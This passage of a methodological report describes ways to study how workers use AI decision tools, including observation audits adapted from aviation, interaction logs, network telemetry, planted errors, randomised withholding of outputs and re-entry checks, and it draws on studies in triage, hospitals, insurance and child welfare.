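| Source | What it adds | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | Intentions and reasons that only the pilot knows | Pilots choose what to report, so the counts do not show how common an event is |
| Accident and major incident reports | A detailed reconstruction from several kinds of evidence | Such events are rare, investigators emphasise different factors, and the crew's intentions may be impossible to recover |
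| Recorded flight data | Measurements of what the aircraft did | They seldom explain why it happened |
| Interviews with airlines and manufacturers | First-hand experience and expert judgement | The answers are subjective |
| Line audits | Ordinary flights, including what crews do well | Airlines own the data, and observers from different airlines may apply different standards |

Audits also supply a baseline. Aircraft malfunctions were a factor in 15% of the accidents that the group reviewed, but observers also recorded malfunctions on about 20% of ordinary flights. Without the second figure, the first might suggest that malfunctions are a major cause of accidents. The two are not strictly comparable, since an investigator may leave out a minor fault that an observer would note, but they show that crews usually cope with malfunctions. An organisation that studies its AI tool only after something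 goes wrong lacks this baseline. If it finds that an operator ignored the tool's output before a serious mistake, it cannot tell whether operators also ignore the output in most cases that end well.

### Extensions to other jobs

The FAA reports that the method has spread to maintenance, air traffic control, flight dispatch, cabin work, customer service and ramp work, which includes servicing aircraft on the ground. In maintenance and ramp work, the observers are colleagues of the people they observe. The FAA argues that workers follow the rules closely when an auditor is watching but soon go back to working as usual when the observer is a peer.

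Observers from the working crew also know where to look. In maintenance, for example, they can recognise when a technician is working around a badly designed tool. They observe during their normal shifts, as often as staffing allows, perhaps once a shift or two to three times a week. Even a small operation can therefore run an audit. Staff can refuse to be observed, and the forms never include their names.

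These jobs need their own codes. For example, an "undesired aircraft state" becomes an "undesired operational state", which can endanger equipment or people as well as the aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, set up a group of experts to develop a version of the audit for air traffic control, called the Normal Operations Safety Survey. In 2002, a major airline began testing a version for dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. An airline that audits both pilots and dispatchers can study the same problem from both sides. A late change to the flight plan, for example, is a threat to the crew but may have started as an error in the dispatch office.

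The extensions the FAA lists are all to other aviation jobs, and none is an audit of an AI tool. However, the FAA says that threat and error management can apply to other high-risk work if experts in that work first analyse the tasks and draw up suitable lists of threats and errors.

### A form for an AI triage tool

The following illustration shows what such a form might look like. The tool, the nurse and the case are all invented.

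Nurses on a telephone advice line enter callers' answers into an AI triage tool, which recommends an ambulance, a doctor's appointment that day or care at home. A nurse who disagrees must record an override and give a reason. The observer, another nurse, listens on a second headset and can see the screen. For each code, the observer answers "yes", "no" or "cannot tell":

- **O, output opened:** the nurse displayed the recommendation.
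- **C, considered:** the nurse visibly responded to it, for example by commenting on it or going back over the case.
- **V, checked by other means:** the nurse tested it in a way that no procedure requires.
- **I, ignored:** the nurse said that they were disregarding it, or finished the case without looking at it.
- **X, inputs changed:** the nurse entered something that differed from what the caller said, or altered an entry after seeing a recommendation.

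| Item | Entry for the invented case |
|---|---|
| Setting | Weekday evening, experienced nurse, nine callers waiting |
| Threats | Long queue; the tool accepts only "yes" or "no" for chest pain and has no answer for pain from an injury |
| Judgement before the output | Told a colleague, "He needs a doctor today" |
| O | Yes. The tool recommended an ambulance |
| C | Yes. Read the recommendation aloud and returned to the question about chest pain |
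| V | Yes. Asked the caller to press on his ribs and say whether it hurt, a question outside the script |
| I | No |
| X | Yes. Changed chest pain from "yes" to "no", after which the tool recommended a doctor that day |
| Errors against procedure | Entered an answer that the caller had not given; did not record an override |
| Result | Nurse advised the caller to see a doctor that day; his later health is unknown |
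| Narrative | The caller had fallen against a table and said his chest hurt. The nurse thought the pain came from his ribs and said, "It'll want an ambulance for everybody." After changing the answer, she glanced at the new recommendation and ended the call. |
| Reviewers' note | Keep both errors. Ask the designers about an answer for pain from an injury. |

The tool's log would probably show this as agreement, because the final recommendation matches the nurse's decision and there is no override. If the software keeps both submissions, an analyst could find the changed answer but might mistake it for a corrected typo. The observer heard the caller say that his chest hurt, and can therefore record the change on the form as input gaming. The observer can also note the informal check and the flaw in the questionnaire that led to the change.

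The "cannot tell" option matters most when observers record whether an operator considered or ignored an output. Suppose observers attend 100 calls and record that nurses ignored the output in 15 and did not ignore it in 45, but mark the other 40 "cannot tell". The true number of calls in which nurses ignored the output could be anywhere from 15 to 55. Without this option, observers would have to guess, and the resulting figure would look more precise than it is.

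The case also raises an ethical problem, because the caller may need the ambulance if the nurse is wrong about the ribs. The FAA's rule is to interrupt only when danger is serious and immediate, but this may be hard for an observer to judge over the phone. The organisation would need to agree in advance when the observer must speak up, and to record any intervention, because it changes the result of the case.

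### Weak points and replies

Classifying errors by comparing what crews do with written procedures works badly if the procedures are wrong. The review before analysis checks whether a procedure exists, but not whether it makes sense. The FAA addresses this by looking at how many people depart from a procedure. If 5% of crews make a particular callout error, those crews may have a problem, but if 50% make it, the problem is probably the procedure. This is a sensible rule of thumb, though it cannot detect a bad procedure that almost everyone follows.

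The written rules may also not cover the most important behaviour. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that when air traffic control disrupted a planned descent, many crews let the automation handle it instead of choosing a better path themselves. Observers seemed to accept this and gave poor ratings only to crews who intervened badly. An audit of an AI tool could similarly miss operators who accept every output, if no rule requires them to do otherwise. The triage form reduces this risk by coding what the nurse did with the output separately from whether she broke a rule.

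Observers may also disagree with each other. Training, trial flights and the analyst's corrections help, but the analyst works from the observer's narrative and cannot add an event the observer missed. The FAA's steps for standardising observers do not include putting two of them on the same flight, which would show directly how often they agree.

Ratings are more vulnerable to this than codes for specific events. Before take-off, observers often rated crews as outstanding for little more than following the required procedures, perhaps because they were used to seeing crews do less. Ratings also did not closely match error codes. Observers gave a poor or marginal rating for managing automation on 43% of flights with a recorded automation error, but also on 22% of flights without one. Some mismatch is reasonable, since a good crew can make a small mistake and a weak crew can avoid one. Still,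 for an AI tool, reporting how often operators changed an input would be safer than reporting how well they "used the tool". An organisation could also have two observers independently code some of the same cases and publish how often they agreed on each code.

Audit observers, like ethnographers, cannot see what people think, and this is the most serious limitation of audits for studying AI tools. The FAA accepts this limitation and recommends combining audits with pilots' voluntary reports, which can reveal reasons an observer cannot know. Audits are still needed because observers notice errors that the crew missed and so could not have reported.

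This division works fairly well in a cockpit, where much of the automation use is visible. The autopilot is either on or off, and two pilots have to tell each other what they are doing. A nurse who works alone gives fewer clues, so an audit will miss some silent non-use unless the observer knows her first judgement. In the triage example, the observer knew it only because the nurse mentioned it to a colleague. Airline observers sometimes ask pilots a few prepared questions when there is time during the flight. An observer on the advice line could also ask the nurse between calls what she had expected the tool to recommend, although the question might make her pay more attention to the next recommendation.

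## Interaction logs and telemetry

Software can record every case that passes through it, including those an operator handles alone at night, whereas an audit observer can attend a few hundred. An interaction log is a file of timestamped events, such as opening a page or submitting a form. Telemetry is data of this kind that the software automatically sends to an employer or vendor. Most logs exist for purposes other than studying operators, such as finding faults, so they often lack entries showing how an operator used an AI output.

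### What a log must contain

In the table, an invented insurance clerk decides whether to pay a claim or send it for investigation. An AI tool recommends one or the other.

| Entry | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement | 09:15:40, clerk enters "pay" | What the clerk would have decided without the tool |
| Output shown | 09:15:42, screen displays "investigate" | Whether the clerk could have seen the output before deciding |
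| Time on the output | 8 seconds | The longest the clerk can have spent reading it |
| Sources opened | 09:15:50, repair invoice; police report never opened | Which evidence the clerk could have compared with the output |
| Edits | 09:16:30, repair cost changes from 4,800 to 4,300 | Whether an input changed after the output appeared |
| Reruns | 09:16:34, clerk resubmits the claim; output is now "pay" | Whether the clerk obtained a different output |
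| Final decision | 09:16:50, clerk pays the claim | Whether the decision matches the first output, the last one or both |

As with the triage nurse, a log of only the last output and the final decision would show the clerk agreeing with the tool. The full log shows that the clerk disagreed with the first output, then changed an amount and got the answer they had wanted from the start. A single case cannot show whether the clerk was correcting a typing error or manipulating the input, but patterns across many claims can give a hint.

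For a tool that writes text, the log also needs the draft and the final version, so that an analyst can compare them.

Workplace logs most often lack the operator's first judgement, made before seeing the tool's output, because someone has to ask for it. If it takes ten seconds to enter, 1,000 cases take a little under three hours of staff time. An organisation can reduce this by asking in a random tenth of cases. The entries may be poor, since a busy operator can type anything to make the output appear. Having to commit to an answer may also affect how operators treat the tool's advice.

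### From events to measures

A raw log is too detailed to read directly. One scroll down a page can produce dozens of events, so analysts first merge these into a single action and remove incomplete records. They then group the actions by case. If there is no case number, they usually divide the log into sessions, starting a new one after a chosen period of inactivity. If someone uses a chatbot at 10:00, 10:02 and 10:09, a five-minute limit produces two sessions and a ten-minute limit produces one.

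Analysts can then calculate five basic measures:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Opening rate | Outputs the operator opened, divided by outputs available to open |
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the AI output, divided by all decisions |
| Override rate | Recorded departures from the output, divided by all decisions |
| Switch rate | Cases where the operator first disagreed and then adopted the AI's answer, divided by all cases of first disagreement |
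| Checking rate | Pieces of needed evidence the operator opened before accepting the output, divided by all pieces needed |

The rate at which operators switch their decisions depends on the denominator used. In their review of laboratory studies, Raees and Papangelis describe the switch measure in the text as the percentage of decisions that people change after seeing the advice, but their formula divides by cases of initial disagreement. An operator who initially disagrees with the advice in 100 of 1,000 cases and switches in 10 scores 1% by the text's definition and 10% by the formula.

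In *Poetic or Prosaic?*, a study of AI-drafted replies to patients, the system generated 66,200 drafts for 30 primary care doctors, presented 21,073 of them and logged 2,264 as used. The doctors therefore used 11% of the drafts they could see, but only 3% of those generated. The 3% is a poor measure of the doctors' opinion of the tool because it includes more than 45,000 drafts that never reached them.

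Published figures do not always include enough detail for readers to catch such problems. In *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use*, Balayn, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2026) examined 111 public documents from major AI developers and found that many described their methods in too little detail or drew broader conclusions than their data supported.

To calculate a checking rate, someone must decide in advance what evidence a case needs. If a claim needs an invoice, a police report and photographs, and the clerk opens two of them before accepting the output, the rate is 67%. Opening the third afterwards does not count. Averages can hide differences in how clerks check, because a clerk who opens half the evidence in every case has the same average rate as one who opens everything in half the cases and nothing in the rest.

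### Why agreement needs a first judgement

Suppose an operator handles 1,000 cases and enters a first judgement in each. That judgement matches the AI's answer in 900 cases. In the other 100, the operator sees the AI's answer, then switches to it 10 times and keeps the original judgement 90 times. The final agreement rate is (900 + 10) / 1,000, or 91%.

That figure overstates the operator's reliance on the tool, because the same operator would have reached 90% without looking at it. The tool's output changed at most 10 decisions. The switch rate of 10% describes its influence much better.

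Without the first judgements, an analyst would see only 910 matches and 90 mismatches. Operators who behave very differently can all produce this record:

| Operator | First agrees | First disagrees | Switches to the AI | Final agreement | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasionally persuaded | 900 | 100 | 10 | 91% | 10% |
| Never uses the output | 910 | 90 | 0 | 91% | 0% |
| Often persuaded | 700 | 300 | 210 | 91% | 70% |

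The override rate does not help either. If all three operators record every remaining disagreement, each has an override rate of 9%.

Even with first judgements, only the 100 disagreements provide data on switching, so the 95% confidence interval for the 10% rate runs from about 5% to 18%. Some operators would also have changed their minds after a second look at the case, with no help from the AI. To separate that effect from the AI's influence, researchers need comparison cases in which they withhold the output.

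A switch can also be a mistake, so Raees and Papangelis distinguish two further measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

Suppose the AI was right in 60 of the 100 disagreements and the operator in 40. If all 10 switches fell among the 60, relative AI reliance is 17% and relative self-reliance is 100%. If they all fell among the 40, the figures are 0% and 75%. The switch rate is 10% in both cases, but in the second, every switch replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Calculating these measures requires the correct answers, which many workplaces learn late or never.

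### AI-drafted replies in hospitals

Patient-record software can store both an AI draft and the message a clinician sent, so hospitals are a good place to study logs from real work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages. In the live trials, clinicians used few drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they used. Researchers often measured these edits using edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another.

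In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied 100 clinicians in 14 specialties at a Dutch academic hospital over 16 weeks. For each patient message, the software showed a draft by GPT-4 and let the clinician start from the draft or a blank page.

The clinicians sent 919 replies and started 529 of them (58%) from the draft. When the team compared each draft with the final message, 302 of the 529 had a word match below 10%, perhaps because some clinicians had clicked on the draft by accident and deleted nearly all of it. The other 227, about a quarter of all replies, had a match of at least 10%. Counting clicks alone would therefore have more than doubled the apparent use of the drafts.

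Even the lower figure depends on how the analyst compares texts. The 10% cut-off is based on a word-overlap score called BLEU-1. On ROUGE-1, another such score, the 302 replies had a median of 0.58, compared with 0.16 for replies that clinicians started from a blank page. Clinicians may therefore have used more of the draft in some of the 302 replies than the cut-off suggests.

The two ways of counting also rank departments differently. Gynaecologists started 69% of their replies from the draft, compared with 44% for nephrologists. But nephrologists passed the 10% cut-off in 67% of the drafts they started from, compared with 27% for gynaecologists. As a share of all replies, that is about 29% in nephrology and 19% in gynaecology, so clicks alone would have wrongly identified gynaecology as the heavier user. These figures are rough because they come from only 68 and 108 replies.

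Word overlap between a draft and a clinician's reply is a poor measure of whether the clinician accepted the draft's advice. In one example, the draft said that norovirus can remain in the stool for up to three weeks after symptoms, and suggested sending a sample after that. The clinician's reply also mentioned three weeks but advised waiting four. The clinician may have taken the three-week figure from the draft or known it already.

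Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues used the log's timestamps to measure how long each reply took. Clinicians who kept at least 10% of a draft took a median of 53 seconds before they began to reply and 74 seconds to write, compared with 34 and 88 seconds for those who started from a blank page. The drafts saved typing time but added reading time, and the total hardly differed (153 and 157 seconds, p = 0.69).

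Before this analysis, the team excluded messages with more than ten minutes of reading or six minutes of writing, because these long times probably reflected interruptions. Each rule removed 4% of messages. The exclusions are reasonable for measuring typical replies, but a study of informal checks might need the excluded messages, because a clinician who phones a colleague about a doubtful draft leaves the same gap in the log as one who takes a break.

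Clinicians who use few drafts may still be choosing the better ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) applied an automated error checker to 1,570 drafts. The checker found an average of 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 in the 1,438 they discarded. Incomplete answers, information about the wrong patient and a lack of empathy were less common in the drafts they used. This suggests that clinicians read at least some drafts and rejected the bad ones. The difference could also arise because simple questions produce better drafts and make clinicians more willing to use them.

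### Longer tasks with many AI answers

Researchers have tried to use finer-grained logs to measure reliance on AI tools in work such as programming or planning. Unlike a reply to a patient, which has one draft and one final version, this work may involve asking a tool dozens of questions, and the finished result may not match any single answer.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour associated with overreliance, which they define as accepting incorrect AI recommendations. They asked 77 participants to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen, all with help from a chatbot that gave plausible but false information. For the article and the trip, they scored overreliance as the share of the planted errors that remained in the participant's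 answer. For the ranking, they used the difference between the participant's results with and without the chatbot.

A browser extension recorded mouse movements, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, deletions and pauses of more than three seconds. The team cut these records into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds. A neural network turned each window into a short list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar windows. Of the 154 groups it found, 54 passed the team's tests for consistency, and 18 of those had clearly high or low overreliance.

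In the trip-planning task, people with high overreliance typically copied and pasted five or six times within a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low overreliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited the pasted text. They also tended to read the task page carefully at the start. In the ranking task, people with high overreliance returned to the chatbot for each item, while those with low overreliance read its answer and then completed the ranking themselves.

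An analyst who counts questions to the tool as checks can easily mistake overreliant users for careful ones. Nine participants in the ranking task paused for a long time and then typed follow-up questions, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" This pattern appeared only in groups with high overreliance. The team had instructed the chatbot to defend its false ranking, and one participant later wrote that "it convinced me". Participants could have exposed the error only with evidence from outside the tool.

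The results are better for generating hypotheses than for judging individuals. Each window has the participant's score for the whole task, so the analysis does not show that errors entered the work during a particular burst of pasting. The 15-minute limits may also have encouraged hurried behaviour. One test kept a group if its overreliance scores did not differ significantly between two sets of data. Small groups can pass this test because they contain too little data to reveal a difference. Liu and colleagues say that they have too little data for a predictive model.

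*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much work an AI tool saved. Software records keystrokes, clicks and screenshots, and reconstructs the work as a sequence of n steps. A language model identifies the steps that involved AI and estimates how an average person would have done each one without it. Replacing the AI-assisted steps with these estimates gives a longer sequence of m steps. The score is (m − n) / m, the fraction of steps the tool saved.

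Suppose a programmer takes 20 steps, three of them with AI, and those three would have taken 13 steps by hand. Without AI, the work would have taken 17 + 13 = 30 steps. The score is therefore (30 − 20) / 30, or 0.33.

The team tested the measure on 40 freelance developers who built web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research suggests that time pressure increases reliance, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The average score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = 0.018). The groups did not differ significantly in the number of interactions with AI, the fraction of time spent on it, the developers' own ratings of mental load or the share of AI-written code in the result, although the last difference was close to significant (p = 0.072).

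This is promising, but it does not establish that the measure works because of the simulated steps. A simpler figure from the same recordings, the share of steps that involved AI, was also higher under time pressure (16.4% against 9.7%, p = 0.03). The score also compares everyone with an average person, so an expert who could have done a job in two steps gets the same credit for "saved" work as a beginner who would have needed ten. It counts only steps, so it does not measure whether anyone verified the result.

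Padmakumar and colleagues also asked the developers ten questions about how their own code worked. Across all the developers, higher scores went with slightly worse answers (a correlation of −0.145). The correlation strengthened to −0.440 when the team left out a cluster of 11 people who had relied heavily on AI and still understood their code. The team chose this cluster after seeing the results, so the stronger correlation is weak evidence. However, five people in the cluster said they had used AI for features they did not know how to build, so a high score can come from someone who is learning.

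A chat log shows what people ask for, but an analyst also needs a record of their work to see what they did with the answer. *RelianceScope* (Jin, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) combined the two for 79 students learning to program a web application with a chatbot. The system saved the code with every message and three seconds after each change. It made an extra entry whenever a single edit added or changed more than two characters, which usually means someone pasted text.

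The researchers divided the records into 427 segments, each about one programming concept, and classified both the student's request and the student's use of the answer as passive, active or constructive. For example, asking for finished code is passive, asking about a specific error is active, and asking for a hint is constructive. Pasting the answer is a passive use, customising it is active, and writing one's own code from it is constructive.

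In 44% of segments, students were passive both in their requests and in how they used the answers. This may be an underestimate, because the coders chose the more engaged label when a segment showed mixed signs. More engaged requests tended to go with more engaged use of the answers, but the link was weak (Somers' D, a measure of association between ordered categories, was 0.092), so the wording of a request does little to predict how a student will use the answer. The edit log was also harder to interpret than the chat, with human coders agreeing on 84% of requests but only 72% of uses.

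These three studies involved students and freelancers doing set tasks, so their percentages do not transfer to clerks or nurses. The logging methods could be used in those jobs if an employer is willing to record what staff type and see, though screenshots from a claims office would also capture customers' private data.

### Network traffic across tools

Jin and colleagues left 11 further logs out of their analysis because the students had pasted in code from elsewhere, presumably another chatbot. The system could record the paste but not any conversation that produced the code. Workplaces have the same problem when staff use unapproved tools.

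Network traffic covers more tools because it records which online services a device contacts. Hu, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *Network Traffic as a Scalable Ethnographic Lens*, tested this method with university students for three weeks. Participants installed a virtual private network (VPN), which sent their traffic through the researchers' server. The server stored the time, the service's address and the amount of data, but not what participants asked or what answers they received. Participants could turn the VPN off.

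The server logged 27.2 million connections from 203 devices, and 4.9% of those connections went to AI services. The team grouped connections into sessions, ending each session after five minutes of inactivity, and found that most lasted only a few minutes. Average daily use per device rose from about one hour to more than seven at the end of the semester, although few students reported changing their habits.

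Use can also be hard to define in network data. Google displays summaries by its Gemini model in ordinary search results, so the researchers counted visits to google.com as Gemini traffic. On one device this produced 80,531 Gemini requests, compared with 15,383 for all other AI tools. The researchers excluded Gemini from total usage time but included it with the other AI services in the overall count, so the 4.9% may partly measure how often students searched the web.

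Network traffic is also poor evidence of how long anyone paid attention to a chatbot, because one left open in a browser tab may keep exchanging data while its user does something else. Traffic is good evidence that a device contacted a service and that contact became more frequent, but it cannot show whether an answer affected a decision. An employer could use it to discover that staff contact an unapproved chatbot every afternoon, then use other methods to find out what they use it for. An employer that monitors only the office network will still miss a clerk who photographs a document with a private phone and sends it to a chatbot over mobile data.

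### What happens outside the log

Logs can show silent non-use if they contain a first judgement or a discarded draft, and they can show reruns that suggest input gaming. They capture informal checks much less well. For example, the Danish radiographer's extra looks at X-rays and questions to a colleague would have appeared in a log as little more than a delay.

A checking rate calculated from a log can be too low, because the log misses evidence that the operator consulted on paper or already knew. It can also be too high, because operators may open a document without reading it. If staff know that their manager watches the rate, some may open documents only to raise it.

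Timestamps have a similar weakness. An output may stay on the screen for 90 seconds because the operator is studying it or because the phone rang. A two-second glance may be careless, or it may be enough for an expert to recognise a familiar mistake. Records of what the operator did during that time are more useful than records of how long it lasted. At Urbanside, the American hospital, a log of zooming and scrolling might have shown the difference between the lung and breast departments, but a log of openings would not have shown it.

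Software updates can change the logged data even when operators' behavior stays the same. Suppose a claims system logs an output as "opened" when a clerk clicks on it, and clerks click on 60% of outputs. An update then displays each output automatically and logs it as "opened" when the page loads. The opening rate jumps to 100%, although clerks pay no more attention to the outputs than before.

The AI tool may also change. In *Poetic or Prosaic?*, doctors kept more of the drafts' wording after developers refined the instructions to the model, so an analyst who ignored the refinements might have concluded that the doctors had become more trusting. Each log entry should therefore include the versions of the software and the AI tool. Before an update, an analyst can also click through a few test cases in the old and new versions, write down every action, and compare those notes with what each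 version recorded.

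## Planted errors, withheld outputs and re-entered inputs

Even a good log may not show whether an AI output affected a decision. *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload* examines 64,870 reports of possible child abuse or neglect in a county in the north-eastern United States, where software gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If a score of 15 or more counts as advice to investigate, the final decision differed from the advice 36% of the time. The 64% agreement, like any agreement rate, is weak evidence that staff relied on the score. They investigated roughly half of all reports, so they would have matched the advice about half the time by chance.

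The departures are also hard to interpret. Staff accepted more low-risk reports when the agency was quiet and rejected more high-risk ones when it was busy. Someone who rejects a high-risk report on a busy day may have ignored the score, or may have considered it and decided the agency had no capacity to act on the report.

Researchers can learn more by changing the work. They can plant a case with a known answer, hide the AI tool's output in randomly chosen cases, or have a second person enter the same case.

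### Planted cases

Airport baggage screening has long used planted cases, in a system called threat image projection. The software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they see a threat. If they spot the planted one, the screen shows that it was a projection, and they then check the unaltered image because the bag may also contain a real threat. If they let the bag through, the screen shows that they missed a projection. The software records the result in either case.

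The hit rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a screener who stops every bag will catch every projected threat image. Likewise, an operator who rejects all of an AI tool's advice will reject every planted error.

Researchers study reliance by planting wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI tool. In the main set of 40 scans, 12 suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%. The drop is strong evidence that the suggestions influenced the radiologists, although they knew no patient depended on their answers.

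A more recent experiment tested advice from a chatbot. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) asked 44 physicians to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult correct advice, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 85% on average, and the second scored 73%. Both groups had the same cases, so differences in case difficulty cannot explain the gap.

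A planted error cannot show whether an operator checked the output or never looked at it, because either operator may give the right answer. Researchers can address this by also planting correct advice on difficult cases, but they first need to measure how staff perform on the same cases without the tool.

| Operator's habit | Wrong advice on a case that staff usually get right alone | Correct advice on a case that staff usually get wrong alone |
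|---|---|---|
| Ignores the output | Usually right | Usually wrong |
| Accepts the output | Wrong | Right |
| Checks the output well | Usually right | Usually right |

An unusually skilled operator who ignores the tool could produce the pattern in the bottom row. The results also do not show how an operator checked the advice, and finding that out would require observation or an interview.

Planted cases are better for assessing a group than an individual. If an operator catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 68% to 99%. Planting hundreds of cases for each person would narrow the interval, but it would take up working time and make the test easier to recognise.

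Planting errors would also make them more common than usual, which can change how well people look for them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects in images resembling baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If an AI tool is wrong in one case in 200 and a tester plants an error in one case in ten, the test may overestimate how many of the tool's real errors staff catch.

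A planted error that reaches a real decision could hurt someone, so safeguards are essential. The safest design uses an invented client or an old case whose outcome is known. The software should mark the case as a test where the operator can't see it, block any payment, treatment or visit that would follow, and reveal the test as soon as the operator decides. It should also keep the case out of official statistics and the tool's training data. If researchers show false advice on a live case, the software must withdraw it before the decision takes effect, show the genuine output and have the operator decide again. In urgent work even that delay may be dangerous, so testers should use a simulation.

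Informal checks complicate these safeguards because operators may make them outside the software. An insurance clerk who doubts a planted claim may phone the garage named on the invoice. The clerk will then discover the test if the garage is invented, or confuse a stranger with a question about a customer if it is real. Testers can provide a phone number that a colleague answers, which also lets them record the check. Staff should know in advance that the organisation plants cases, though not which ones, and that nobody will face discipline over the results.

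### Withheld outputs

Researchers can also find out what an output adds by having software choose at random which cases display it. Random selection makes the cases with and without the output similar in other respects, so a sufficiently large difference in decisions is evidence that the output had an effect. If a manager instead hid the output whenever the office was quiet, the comparison would mix the effect of the output with the effect of workload.

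Douglas County, whose caseworkers rarely changed their minds in the recorded meetings, introduced its risk score through a randomised trial. The trial began in February 2019 and was planned to last a year, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025) report the results in *Algorithms and Decision-Making*. The county randomised by team and day, so a team might have the scores for one day's meeting but not for the next.

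The effects were small. Access reduced the time teams spent on each report by about 5%, according to a review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), which cites an earlier version of the paper. That is roughly 36 seconds of the 12-minute average in the recorded meetings. Eiermann and colleagues, who include all three of the trial's authors, report that teams with access were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to close low-risk ones. The pandemic disrupted the trial, which was too small to detect effects on what later happened to the children.

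Small effects on decisions are very hard to measure this way. Suppose teams normally investigate 30% of reports and the score changes one decision in 100, always from closing the report to investigating it. A trial would need about 33,000 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change.

Randomising whole meetings makes the problem worse, because decisions made by the same people on the same day tend to be alike. With five reports per meeting and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4, so 1,000 reports give as much information as about 714 independent ones.

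If a large trial still finds no difference in decisions, people may be silently not using the output, or they may already know what it shows. A caseworker who has just read that a family has 29 earlier reports learns little from a high score, as one in Douglas County said. Such a caseworker might read every score carefully and never have a reason to change a decision.

Other measurements can help separate these explanations. Operators who use the output as a summary may look up fewer records or finish sooner, while those who ignore it have no reason to. The time saving in Douglas County therefore suggests that the scores had some use, perhaps as a signal to stop discussing a report, though it is a single small estimate. Researchers can also ask both groups for a first judgement and compare only the cases where that judgement conflicts with the score. If operators change their minds equally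 often with or without seeing the score, redundancy is a much less likely explanation.

Opposite effects on different cases can also cancel out. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) found something like this with a similar tool in Larimer County, also in Colorado. Over 17 months, the software randomly showed or hid the scores for 4,681 children. Showing the scores didn't change the overall rate of investigation or the rate for children with high scores. But when teams could see the scores, they investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health.

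Children in the group with access had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six types of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). The index result only just passes the usual test of significance, so it needs replication. If it holds, it shows that people can rely on a score without following it. The teams may have done this by focusing on information the model lacked, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances, since they wrote more about it in their notes when the score was available.

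In Larimer County, Grimon and Mills randomised by household instead of by meeting, so each family stayed in the same group throughout. Agencies often receive several reports about the same family. If each new report had even odds of having a score available, seven in eight families with three reports would have a score available at least once, and the comparison group would gradually disappear.

The drawback is that the same workers handled families whose scores were shown and families whose scores were hidden. If seeing scores taught them to look harder at a family's history, they may also have done so when the score was hidden, and the trial would underestimate the tool's effect. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design trials in which people are repeatedly exposed to an algorithm.

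These trials measure the effect of having access to an output, not the effect of using it. The teams in Larimer County wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. If access made no difference in the other cases, the average effect when they consulted the score was 0.05 / 0.73, or about 0.07 standard deviations. But the teams may have ignored some of the scores they wrote down.

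Withholding an output is easiest to justify when a tool is new and nobody knows whether it helps. Once there is good evidence that the tool prevents harm, withholding its output for some cases may be unethical.

### Entering the same case twice

Neither of these tests shows whether operators alter what they put into a tool. To check this, an organisation can have a second person re-enter a random sample of finished cases. That person works from the original material, such as a recorded call or a set of documents, without seeing the first entries or the output. They use a test copy of the software so that nothing they enter affects the client.

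Some entries will differ because of typing errors and honest disagreement, so the direction of the differences is more informative than their number. Suppose a benefits office re-enters 200 cases, and the tool's recommendation changes in 40 of them. If the original entries favoured the applicant in about 20 of the 40, ordinary error could explain the differences. If they favoured the applicant in 32, the differences would be hard to attribute to chance, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance in only about 2 of 10,000 samples.

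A one-sided pattern still has innocent explanations. The first operator may have met the applicant and learned something that isn't in the file, or the questionnaire may be so unclear that people who speak to applicants interpret it more generously than people who read about them. The test can also miss a distortion that the whole office shares, because a colleague who re-enters the cases may repeat it. At the child welfare agency that Saxena and Guha studied, experienced caseworkers taught newcomers how to adjust their ratings, so the person re-entering cases there would have to come from elsewhere.

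Comparing operators takes less work because nobody has to enter anything again. If cases go to whoever is free, operators on the same shift should see a similar mix over time and enter similar values. Suppose each of 20 clerks handles 100 claims, and on average they record an injury in 40% of them. The standard error for one clerk is about 5 percentage points, so the highest of the 20 could easily reach 50% by chance, but a clerk at 60% would stand out. That clerk may be exaggerating, asking better questions, or receiving the injury claims because colleagues know they handle them well.

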